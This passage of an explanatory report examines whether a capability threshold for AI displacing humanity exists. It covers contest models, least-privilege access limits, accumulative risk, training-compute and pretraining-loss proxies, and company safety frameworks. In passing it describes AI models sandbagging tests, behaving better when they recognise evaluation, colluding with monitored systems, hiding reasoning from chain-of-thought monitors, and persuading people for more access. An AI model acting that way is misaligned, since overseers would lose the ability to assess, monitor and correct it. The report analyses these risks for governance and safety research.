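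The number of attempts matters too. An AI with a 14 per cent chance of success would have a 53 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, and one success could be enough if the loss is permanent. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, though, because people who noticed a failed takeover would learn from it and probably strengthen their defences.

The defenders can also use AI. If their AI improves as fast as the AI they are defending against, the ratio stays the same however capable both become. But this works only if they can trust their own AI. If it secretly cooperated with the system it was monitoring, it would add to C instead of D, and the defenders would think they were safer than they were.

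### Limiting access instead of capability

In their *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a usable definition of loss of control. They found no agreement on which capabilities AI would need to cause it, which smaller abilities make up those capabilities, or what level of each is dangerous. For example, researchers disagree about whether an AI would have to be able to copy itself to sustain itself outside human control. There is also no agreed way to assess abilities in combination. A system could be just below the limit for each of five abilities and still be dangerous because of their combined effect.

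Stix and colleagues therefore recommend acting on three things that people can already control. The first is the deployment context, meaning what the system is for and where it works. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is much less worrying than one that helps the army choose targets. The second is the system's affordances, its technical means of affecting the world, such as an email account. The third is its permissions, the actions it is authorized to take. For instance, a system may be able to reach a social media site but be allowed only to read posts there.

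Their main rule is least privilege, an old principle in computer security under which a system gets only the access it needs for its task. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

This approach avoids two problems with capability thresholds. A company can check a system's permissions before switching it on, and the system can't make them look narrower by deliberately failing a test. But the list of permissions can miss indirect routes to harm. An AI that can read a database but not change it could still write a misleading report that persuades an employee to make the change.

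Stix and colleagues acknowledge that much more advanced AI might persuade people to give it more access, or get around restrictions on its access by itself. The restrictions therefore work only against AI below a certain level of skill at persuasion and hacking, and that level is itself a capability threshold. It depends on how good the restrictions are, so it differs from one company to another.

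Stix and colleagues also expect commercial and strategic pressure to give AI wider access. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability" unless people manage this pressure well. In that state, AI has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control. An ordinary malfunction could trigger one, so giving AI the right goals wouldn't remove the danger, and people would have to keep it in check indefinitely.

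However, much of what researchers call loss of control would not displace humanity. Stix and colleagues collected 40 scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to compare by severity and by how hard they would be to stop. Eight of those 12 involved great damage that people could eventually contain.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and reject the idea of a capability threshold beyond which humanity can't stay in control. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, summarised by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), bases this on a division of intelligence into capability and power. *AGI is not a milestone* defines capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to modify the environment. Unlike capability, which is a property of the system, power depends on how people design the environment in which the system works.

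Their example is a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. It begins with abilities such as proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels, then adds activities such as ordering materials and giving people directions. A laboratory can test whether a model can prove a theorem, but the model can order materials only if someone lets it. Similarly, however capable AI becomes, it might never do the whole job of a medical researcher if society doesn't let it run large experiments on people.

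Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, makes a similar distinction between intelligence and power, but with a different argument. Patel argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, then Stalin may have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Brilliant physicists don't run the world, and a president is powerful because millions of people consider the government legitimate.

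Capability and power are different, but that doesn't mean people can always choose how much power AI has, because some capabilities are means of getting power without permission. Whether a burglar gets into a house depends on the lock as well as on his skill, but the owner can't keep him out just by deciding to. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds only if people can enforce their choices against AI at every level of capability, including a level at which it is better than they are at deception and hacking.

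Narayanan and Kapoor respond to such objections in their longer essay. They expect businesses to have strong reasons not to use AI without adequate oversight, as has happened with self-driving cars, and they want regulation to strengthen those reasons. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that risks arise when people deploy AI, and that a long chain of causes separates a gain in capability from its effects on society, which gives people many opportunities to intervene. The chain could be much shorter inside an AI company, though, where a new model can start writing code and running experiments before the public has heard of it.

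Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep getting more capable. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they accept that they could be wrong to doubt recursive self-improvement, and they want early warning systems for it. In their guide, they describe their approach to potentially catastrophic risks as resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks and recover. In terms of the contest formula, this amounts to recommending a higher D. Their disagreement with those who fear a takeover is therefore largely about whether institutions can keep up with AI.

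### Why people might give power away

Even if people decide how much power AI gets, they might decide badly, because companies and countries make these decisions separately while competing with each other. Suppose two banks each earn 10 if both have people check their AI's decisions, and 7 if neither does, because errors become common. If only one bank drops the checks, it earns 14 and its rival earns 4. Each bank earns more by dropping the checks whatever the other does, so both drop them and earn 7 instead of 10.

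This example also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's call for regulation. A fine of 5 for dropping the checks would make it profitable for both banks to keep them. A government can impose such a fine within its own country, but nobody can easily fine a rival government. So the competition argument is stronger for armies and for companies in different countries than for two banks with the same regulator.

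Capability and power are therefore linked even when AI isn't trying to gain power. The better AI gets at a job, the more it costs to insist on human approval. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment relies on the resulting pressure to remove humans from decisions. Patel also expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but had little power and died in poverty. Britain had many people like him, and they helped it build an empire. Similarly, firms run by AI might control most of the economy even if no single AI system had much authority.

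Giving AI power amounts to displacement only if people can't take it back. A firm that lets AI set its prices can probably reverse the decision next week. Reversing it would be much harder if every competitor had done the same, customers expected instant quotes, and the staff who used to set prices had retired. All of these obstacles can arise without the AI becoming more capable.

### Risk that builds up

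In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until some further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with the usual picture of a catastrophe, which has a decisive moment when a system escapes or attacks. She compares the accumulative process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total can cause serious and perhaps irreversible harm.

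She treats the economy, politics and the military as connected systems. A small disturbance in one can spread to the others and grow as they react to it, just as one trader's error can set off a chain of automated trades. If the systems are already fragile, the disturbance may push them past a tipping point. The final event can be modest because the earlier damage has removed society's ability to absorb it.

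Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and people change their behaviour because they think someone is always watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For example, a government needs public trust to manage mass unemployment, but it has lost much of that trust through surveillance and false information.

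The contest formula shows how AI could cross a threshold because the defence weakened. Suppose AI is 0.8 times as strong as the defence and m is 8, so its chance of winning is 14 per cent. If the defence then loses 40 per cent of its strength, that chance rises to 91 per cent, even though the AI hasn't changed. Testing each new model for dangerous capabilities would not detect the increase.

The scenario describes how such a collapse could happen but doesn't estimate its likelihood. Its weakest step is the last one, because societies have recovered from terrible wars and plagues. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way, but the collapse would be permanent only if something eventually prevented recovery. She doesn't specify the critical level of accumulated harm, but suggests setting it by combining risk assessment, historical precedents and expert judgement, and continuing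 to revise it as society changes.

This kind of risk also differs from a takeover. Chin and colleagues point out that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without AI gaining it. It differs from gradual disempowerment too, since people could lose their influence in an economy that grew fast and never collapsed. A collapse would count as displacement only if the survivors could never regain the power to decide their own future.

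### The last chance to act

Even if AI could take control only above a definite level of capability, people might have to act long before it reached that level. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that planning should focus on the point of no return, when it becomes too late to do much about the risk. That point could come years before AI has any political control.

In one of his examples, a company has a superhuman system safely contained but doesn't know how to align it with what people want. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there isn't enough time to persuade them not to. In another, fairly narrow AI systems are making so much money that opponents of regulation can block any attempt to slow development. In a third, AI tools for persuasion have left the public so divided that no warning gets a fair hearing. The AI in this last case might be good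 only at persuasion, so the point of no return could come at a much lower level of general capability than a takeover would require.

Past this point, the locked-up system and its rivals might still be harmless, but if they weren't, people could no longer do much about it.

The point of no return depends on who is acting and what they can do. In 1900, an infected wound could become untreatable within days, whereas antibiotics now give doctors much more time. A government that can shut down a data centre in an afternoon can wait longer than one that needs two years to pass a law first. The point may come even earlier for a researcher with little influence. Influence also tends to fade gradually, so there may be no single day when it disappears.

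The contest formula can illustrate why it is tempting to delay safeguards. Suppose the ratio of AI's strength to the defence's grows by 5 per cent a month, and new safeguards take six months to put in place. To have them ready before the ratio passes 0.8, people must start when it is about 0.6. With m at 8, the AI's chance of winning at that point is still under 2 per cent, and many people would consider it too early to pay for expensive safeguards. Six months later, the chance would be about 14 per cent and rising fast.

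A developer can sometimes avoid this problem by delaying a release until the safeguards are ready. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about "control lag", in which AI systems change faster than people can assess the changes and respond. The lag is dangerous only if the changes go beyond what existing safeguards can handle and developers deploy them anyway, which competition makes more likely.

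### Clear cases without an exact line

A threshold can be real even if the danger depends on so many things that nobody can ever say exactly where it begins. No particular number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, yet some people are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. Similarly, a chess program on a laptop clearly can't displace humanity, while AI that ran every army, power station and chip factory without human help, and could defeat any attempt to remove it, clearly could. Many possible systems lie between these two, and people who knew all the facts could still disagree about them.

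Part of the disagreement would be about what counts as control. Chin and colleagues stress that control is relative to a person or group and to a level of decision. A minister might no longer understand a budget that AI has drawn up, but parliament could still reject it and voters could still replace the government. Whether humans have lost control depends on whether we mean the minister, parliament or the country.

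A vague threshold is different from a sharp one that nobody has located. Research might locate a sharp threshold, if one exists, but it can only tell us more about the systems near a vague one, which has no exact point to find. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because the moment when people lose control may be hard to identify, especially in advance. That difficulty could come from either vagueness or ignorance.

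A vague boundary is easy to cross by accident. Giving a safe system one more permission rarely seems to make it unsafe, so a manager who considers each request separately could approve a hundred of them and end up with a system nobody would have approved at the start. A limit set in advance prevents this, even if it could reasonably have been slightly higher or lower.

The limit should be near the edge of the clearly safe cases, not in the middle of the doubtful ones. The margin between the limit and the danger has to allow for the progress AI makes while people respond, errors in measurement, and defences that may weaken. A larger margin restricts some systems that would have done no harm, but people can loosen a limit that is too strict, and they can't undo displacement.

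Because the threshold depends on the world, the limit needs revising even when the AI stays the same. Better defences could justify raising the limit, and greater reliance on AI could justify lowering it. A system that a company judged safe in January might need a new assessment in June if the company had since dismissed everyone who could do the system's work.

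## Can a single number mark the threshold?

Nobody can put a number on AI's ability to take control or on society's ability to prevent it. Lawmakers and companies that want a limit have therefore looked for a proxy they can measure instead. The two main candidates are the amount of computation used to train a model and the model's average error in predicting text.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

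Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model could pose a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pretraining. New York's RAISE Act also sets a threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news site 机器之心.

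A developer can calculate training compute before switching on a single chip. In training, each token takes about six operations for every weight in the model, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weight afterwards. A model with 100 billion weights that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is just under the European line. An exam, by contrast, requires a finished model, and the model might do badly on purpose.

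A compute threshold also exempts universities and small companies, because few organisations spend enough on one model to reach it. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. At the same rates, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million.

Lawmakers had some reason to expect capability to rise with compute, because for years models had improved at a fairly predictable rate as developers made them larger and trained them on more text. But the rate differed between developers. Google's LaMDA needed five times as much computation as GPT-3 for simple arithmetic. Neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ FLOP marks a known change in what models can do.

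### Strong models below the line

Better methods let developers get the same ability from less computation. If software efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁵ in two years and one month. At the tenfold annual rate in another estimate they listed, this would take one year. The models that fall below a fixed legal compute threshold therefore get stronger every year.

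On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that this was already happening. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some were trained with considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that he attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter on that post points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

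Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about two years of progress. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. His argument is more credible because the rule would burden his own company, but outsiders can't check the comparison because developers keep their figures secret.

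Even a low compute threshold would miss much of the computation that makes a model good. A company could spend 10²⁷ FLOP on experiments to find a better training method, then use that method in a final run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It could also train a small model on a large model's answers, which passes on part of the large model's ability with little computation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, 机器之心 reports. But he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without slowing its research, even if it never used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run.

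Reinforcement learning also makes a model's total training compute hard to interpret. SB 53 counts a FLOP of reinforcement learning the same as a FLOP of pretraining. But a modest amount of reinforcement learning on mathematics might improve a model's mathematical ability more than a much larger amount of extra pretraining, so two models with the same total can have very different abilities.

This matters for treaties as well as company rules. backslashN worries about proposed international agreements that would have inspectors monitor large groups of chips. One such plan would allow companies to publish better algorithms, assuming that only monitored sites would have enough computing power to use them. If developers can train frontier models with less and less computation, unmonitored sites will eventually have enough too.

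Regulators can still use a compute threshold to decide which developers must test their models and report the results, as long as nobody assumes that a model below the threshold is safe.

### What pretraining loss measures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki recommended that companies compare their models by a different proxy, pretraining loss. It measures how much a model has learned from its training data, regardless of how much computation that took.

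Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". At each step, the model sees the words so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, takes the natural logarithm and drops the minus sign. The average of these numbers is the loss. With invented probabilities, and treating each word as one token, the calculation looks like this:

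| Next word | Probability the model gave it | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| **Average** | | **2.00** |

Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 7.4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely words. If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.10, the loss would fall to 1.77 and the perplexity to 5.8.

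A model with a lower loss also lets a computer compress text into a smaller file, because the file has to store only what the model fails to predict. Pachocki thinks that most of the intelligence in today's AI comes from training better and better compressors. This makes some sense, because a model that understands what a program is for can predict the program's next line better than a model that has only learned common phrases.

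### The abilities along OpenAI's curve

OpenAI tested its models on code from its private collection, which they had not seen in training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the results and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The third column shows each loss as the geometric mean probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability | New abilities |
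|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.8 | above 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
| Not yet reached | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

A rise from 37 to 47 per cent seems small for the difference between a chatbot and a system that can solve famous mathematical problems. Soon after OpenAI's staff took the last step, to the model at about 0.76, they saw solutions to long-standing problems appear one after another in a single chat thread. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, although he doesn't know what they will be and suspects nobody is testing for them. According to KIberblick, he thinks AI research could see a similar burst of results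 as early as 2027.

OpenAI could reach that range soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. By November OpenAI had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732. At the new rate, a successor would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with nearly a year and a half at the old rate.

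The sudden bend may be partly an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord had this concern, and that OpenAI admits it had little test data. Ord also pointed out that recent models are trained more on code, which could lower their loss on code without making them better at much else. This seems to matter little for open-weight models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested such models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and models with a low loss on one tended to have a low loss on the others.

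Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone, and would then set the next limit. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read a model's intermediate reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects chain-of-thought monitoring to work less well as loss falls.

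Loss stays useful for longer than exams, which go out of date once models master them. The hardest tier of FrontierMath lasted about 14 months, while OpenAI has been able to use the same loss measure since GPT-3.5. A developer can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so there is time to stop.

### The weaknesses Pachocki concedes

Pachocki himself lists four problems. One is that companies test on different data, so their figures aren't comparable. They also divide text into different tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 12. If one divides the passage into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75.

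Both differences have large effects. Anthropic's figures start at 0.313 for the first Claude, from March 2023, so a limit of 0.70 that ignored these differences would have prohibited a model that is now far out of date. Testers can correct for the number of tokens by dividing the total by the number of characters instead, and several OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments would be easy. A neutral body would also need a shared set of private test texts. Companies could probably solve this practical problem if they wanted to.

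The second weakness is that loss doesn't show what a model can do. A regulator can't tell from a loss of 0.76 whether the model can break into a bank, so the figure is useful only to people who already believe that new abilities come with lower loss.

The third is that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning can greatly improve a model without lowering its pretraining loss. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Anyone who watched only the loss would have concluded that AI was hardly improving in that time.

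Finally, nobody knows how low the loss can go. No model can predict text perfectly, because some choices are arbitrary, such as whether a programmer calls a variable "total" or "sum". Going from 0.70 to 0.69 would remove a twentieth of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss were 0.50, but half of it if the lowest were 0.68. A drop of 0.01 could therefore represent more progress as models approach the limit.

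### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised OpenAI for sharing its data and published Anthropic's own curve. He called loss an excellent tool for research, such as forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His main evidence compares loss with Anthropic's capability index, a private version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the web page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic built the index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly the company's own. The index uses item response theory, which jointly estimates how hard each test is and how able each model is. Doing well on a hard test therefore counts for more than doing well on an easy one, and models don't all have to take the same tests. According to the same page, little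 data connects Anthropic's private tests with the public ones, so the index's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

机器之心 reports these figures from Kaplan's essay, with loss as OpenAI measured it:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but differ by 15.5 points on the index. o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which OpenAI improved through reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two.

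Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their index scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5. A limit would also have to apply before release, because a developer's strongest model may be internal. In November, Anthropic's strongest released model, Fable 5.2, had a loss of 0.237 and an index score of 179.4, but the company also had an internal model with a loss of 0.225 and an index score of 186.3.

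Loss still has some use, because it and the capability index move together over several years. From the Sonnet models to the November model, Anthropic's loss fell by a fifth while the index rose by more than 45 points. But the two can diverge widely from one model to the next, and a limit has to be accurate for individual models. 机器之心 also notes METR's finding that OpenAI's loss accelerated sharply in 2026 without an equally large change in the capability index, so the relation between the two measures seems to change over time.

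### How a developer could raise its loss

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game a limit on loss. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Developers normally gradually shrink the adjustments to a model's weights near the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. If they skipped part of this step, the loss would stay higher, but reinforcement learning could make up the difference later. They could also raise the loss by giving the model an additional training goal or leaving it unfamiliar with the format of the test texts.

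None of this would cost a company much, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. Making a model look weak on a capability index is harder. The company would have to release a worse product or lie about its scores, and auditors would have a better chance of catching the lie.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme example, a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test data makes its loss infinite. A less obvious version could also raise the loss. If one token in 1,000 contains a Z and the model gives each of these a probability of e⁻⁶⁰, they add 60/1,000, or 0.06, to the average loss. That would raise a loss of 0.70 to 0.76 with almost no effect on what the model could do.

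Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, think competent auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, then giving the model some extra training to bring out hidden abilities. Deciding what counts as a trick could be harder. A company might train a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words because this works better, which would raise the ordinary loss as a side effect. Davidmanheim thinks most alternative measures are even easier to game, but agrees that a company could deliberately worsen its model's score on a known set of texts.

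A limit on loss shifts the main worry from models hiding their abilities in exams to cheating by companies, which inspectors at least know how to investigate. Loss is calculated directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to ordinary text, and a newly pretrained model has had no reinforcement learning that might teach it to mislead testers.

### Would a limit push companies towards riskier training?

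Kaplan also worries about companies that obey the limit. If they couldn't improve pretraining, they would probably apply much more intense reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models. They might even move ordinary text prediction into that stage, where the limit wouldn't apply.

He thinks this could be more dangerous. Pretraining has a simple goal, whereas reinforcement learning at Anthropic uses thousands of environments, each with its own rewards. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, intense training can teach the model to chase high scores instead of doing what people want. 机器之心 reports that he links some recent alignment failures to faulty environments.

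As evidence, Kaplan compares four models that Anthropic put through the same round of later training. An automated audit scored them for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. From the smallest base model to the largest, the scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary because Fable 5.2 was the best at recognising that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason. Four models from one company are also too few to settle the matter. The comparison keeps the later training roughly the same, so it doesn't test what happens when a company makes that training much more intense.

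However, models with lower loss can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning somewhat harder to follow, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 can control what it writes there better than earlier models could. Kaplan replies that stronger pretraining also produces stronger monitors. This may be true, but a stronger monitor is of little use if the model no longer writes down the reasoning that would reveal misbehavior.

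He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with other measurements, such as a model's capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how often people take part in that research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would test unreleased models, and a company would wait some days before using a new model for its own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes similar measurements, covering the share of research that AI does, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power.

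Several measurements together are harder to game than one, but they can conflict, which a single number was supposed to prevent. For example, loss may be below the limit while the capability index is acceptable and AI's share of research is rising. Companies then need a rule for deciding whether to stop. If they negotiate that rule after seeing the results, they can choose whichever measurement lets them continue.

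### How much would a limit slow progress?

Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when their loss stays the same. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted their scores on Epoch AI's index from their loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent (95 per cent interval 35 to 75) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, their scores would rise by about 14 points in two years under a limit, instead of 27.

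So a limit might roughly halve the speed of progress, but probably no more. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the most advanced models, especially if a limit led companies to put all their effort into reinforcement learning, which would make the slowdown smaller. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways to build stronger systems despite the limit.

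They also point out that a limit on the models companies train doesn't stop researchers from discovering better methods, a problem that better measurement wouldn't solve. A company could apply the accumulated discoveries all at once if the limit ended or the company broke it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on Epoch AI's index takes about 15 per cent more software efficiency, so if efficiency tripled during a one-year limit, the first model afterwards could jump by nearly eight points. Someone could also steal the methods and use them before the limit ended. Reinforcement learning would continue under Pachocki's proposal, so the build-up of unused methods would be somewhat smaller than under a limit on all capabilities.

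Larsen and colleagues still support the limit. They think that companies urgently need to slow down, and that a build-up is harmful overall only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the delay did good. If companies kept the limit or relaxed it gradually, they might never release the whole build-up at once. The other proposals have the same problem, since a company that had moved its chips from capability research to safety research could move them back just as quickly. Larsen and colleagues also expect people to notice the worst cases of gaming and improve the rules, provided a reasonable third party applies them.

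This is a good argument for a limit on loss as a first step, but it depends on further steps following. Larsen and colleagues admit that a weak rule might crowd out a better one, but they think the benefits of any shared standard probably outweigh this risk. They would prefer to restrict research into better pretraining methods as well.

Another option is to restrict the computing power companies use to improve AI, whatever the resulting models look like. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which work such a rule should cover. They consider a perfect classification impossible and would rather restrict some harmless work than let companies avoid the rule by relabeling their most important research. Restricting computing power avoids the mismatch between loss and capability. But it only slows progress,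 so a company could still reach any level of capability if it kept going long enough.

### Which value would be dangerous?

Even an accurate measure that nobody could game wouldn't show where to set the limit. Pachocki chose the range from 0.68 to 0.70 by extending a trend, and says he doesn't know what will happen in that range. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI matched abilities to loss values only after training the models, so its curve shows where past abilities appeared but can't yet be used to forecast a particular ability.

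One reason is that loss is an average over all the test data. Suppose a model learns a dangerous skill that affects only one token in 10,000, and the probability it gives to the right token in those places rises from 1 to 99 per cent. Its loss falls by less than 0.0005, which would be too small to see on OpenAI's curve. A slight improvement in predicting brackets in code could lower the loss much more.

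To connect a value of the loss with displacement, researchers would have to show which abilities a model has at that value, and then whether a system with those abilities could overcome human resistance. The second question depends on how many copies are running, what they can access and how well people can defend themselves, none of which affects the loss. Researchers also can't estimate the dangerous value from past cases, because AI has never displaced humanity. Training compute and Anthropic's index have the same problem, since no study connects 10²⁶ FLOP, or an index score of 200, with a probability of losing control.

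Nobody can calculate a safety margin without knowing where the danger begins. If it began at a loss of 0.69 and developers needed six months to prepare, they would have to start at about 0.77, given the rate of progress since February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which has been released, is already past that point with a loss of 0.761. If the danger began at 0.50, developers could wait more than a year, and the evidence doesn't favour either figure.

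Under the simple version of the limit that Larsen and colleagues analyse, developers would not train any model with a lower loss than the best existing one for at least a few months. This doesn't require choosing a threshold number. It requires only the judgement that going further now is too risky, and some confidence that people can manage the models they already have. But that confidence is based on models with today's reinforcement learning, tools and permissions. A company could improve all of these without changing the base model, and its systems could become much more dangerous while the base model's loss stayed the same.

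## How have companies and governments defined the dangerous level?

The largest AI developers have set their own thresholds because they want to keep releasing models before researchers discover where the danger begins. These thresholds appear in safety frameworks, documents in which a company promises certain precautions once its models have certain abilities. Governments and campaigners have focused more on defining superintelligence.

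### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with ways AI could cause severe harm, such as helping a terrorist make a biological weapon. It then describes the abilities a model would need to reach each of two levels, "High" and "Critical". Staff decide which test scores would suggest that a model has reached a level, then run automated tests on each new frontier model. Experts can investigate further, for example with laboratory studies. An internal advisory group reviews the results and recommends what to do, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

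Crossing a threshold usually requires a developer to add safeguards, not to stop. OpenAI must have safeguards against severe harm in place before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also needs them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

OpenAI treats each test result as a minimum estimate of a model's capability, since somebody may later find a way to draw out more. Google DeepMind also builds in a margin through the "alert thresholds" in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which should give warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

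OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. An attack could do that and still leave humans in charge. The framework largely misses gradual disempowerment, because a rich and healthy society in which AI made all the important decisions would have suffered no severe harm by this definition.

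### Thresholds for misuse and for loss of control

OpenAI describes High capabilities as those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Critical capabilities as those that create "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". In cybersecurity, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't know about) in many well-defended systems without human help, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system "given only a high level desired goal". In biology, a High model helps a novice create a known threat, while a Critical one helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one or carries out the whole process itself using laboratory equipment.

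The thresholds in OpenAI's framework mainly cover misuse, in which a person uses the model to do harm. The abilities most relevant to a takeover are in a separate list of "research categories", which includes a model acting for a long time without human direction, copying itself while resisting shutdown, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI thinks it doesn't yet understand some of these dangers well enough to set thresholds for them. Persuasion is on almost every list of the abilities needed for a takeover, but OpenAI stopped tracking it under the framework in 2025 because it judged that the risks don't fit its definition of severe harm.

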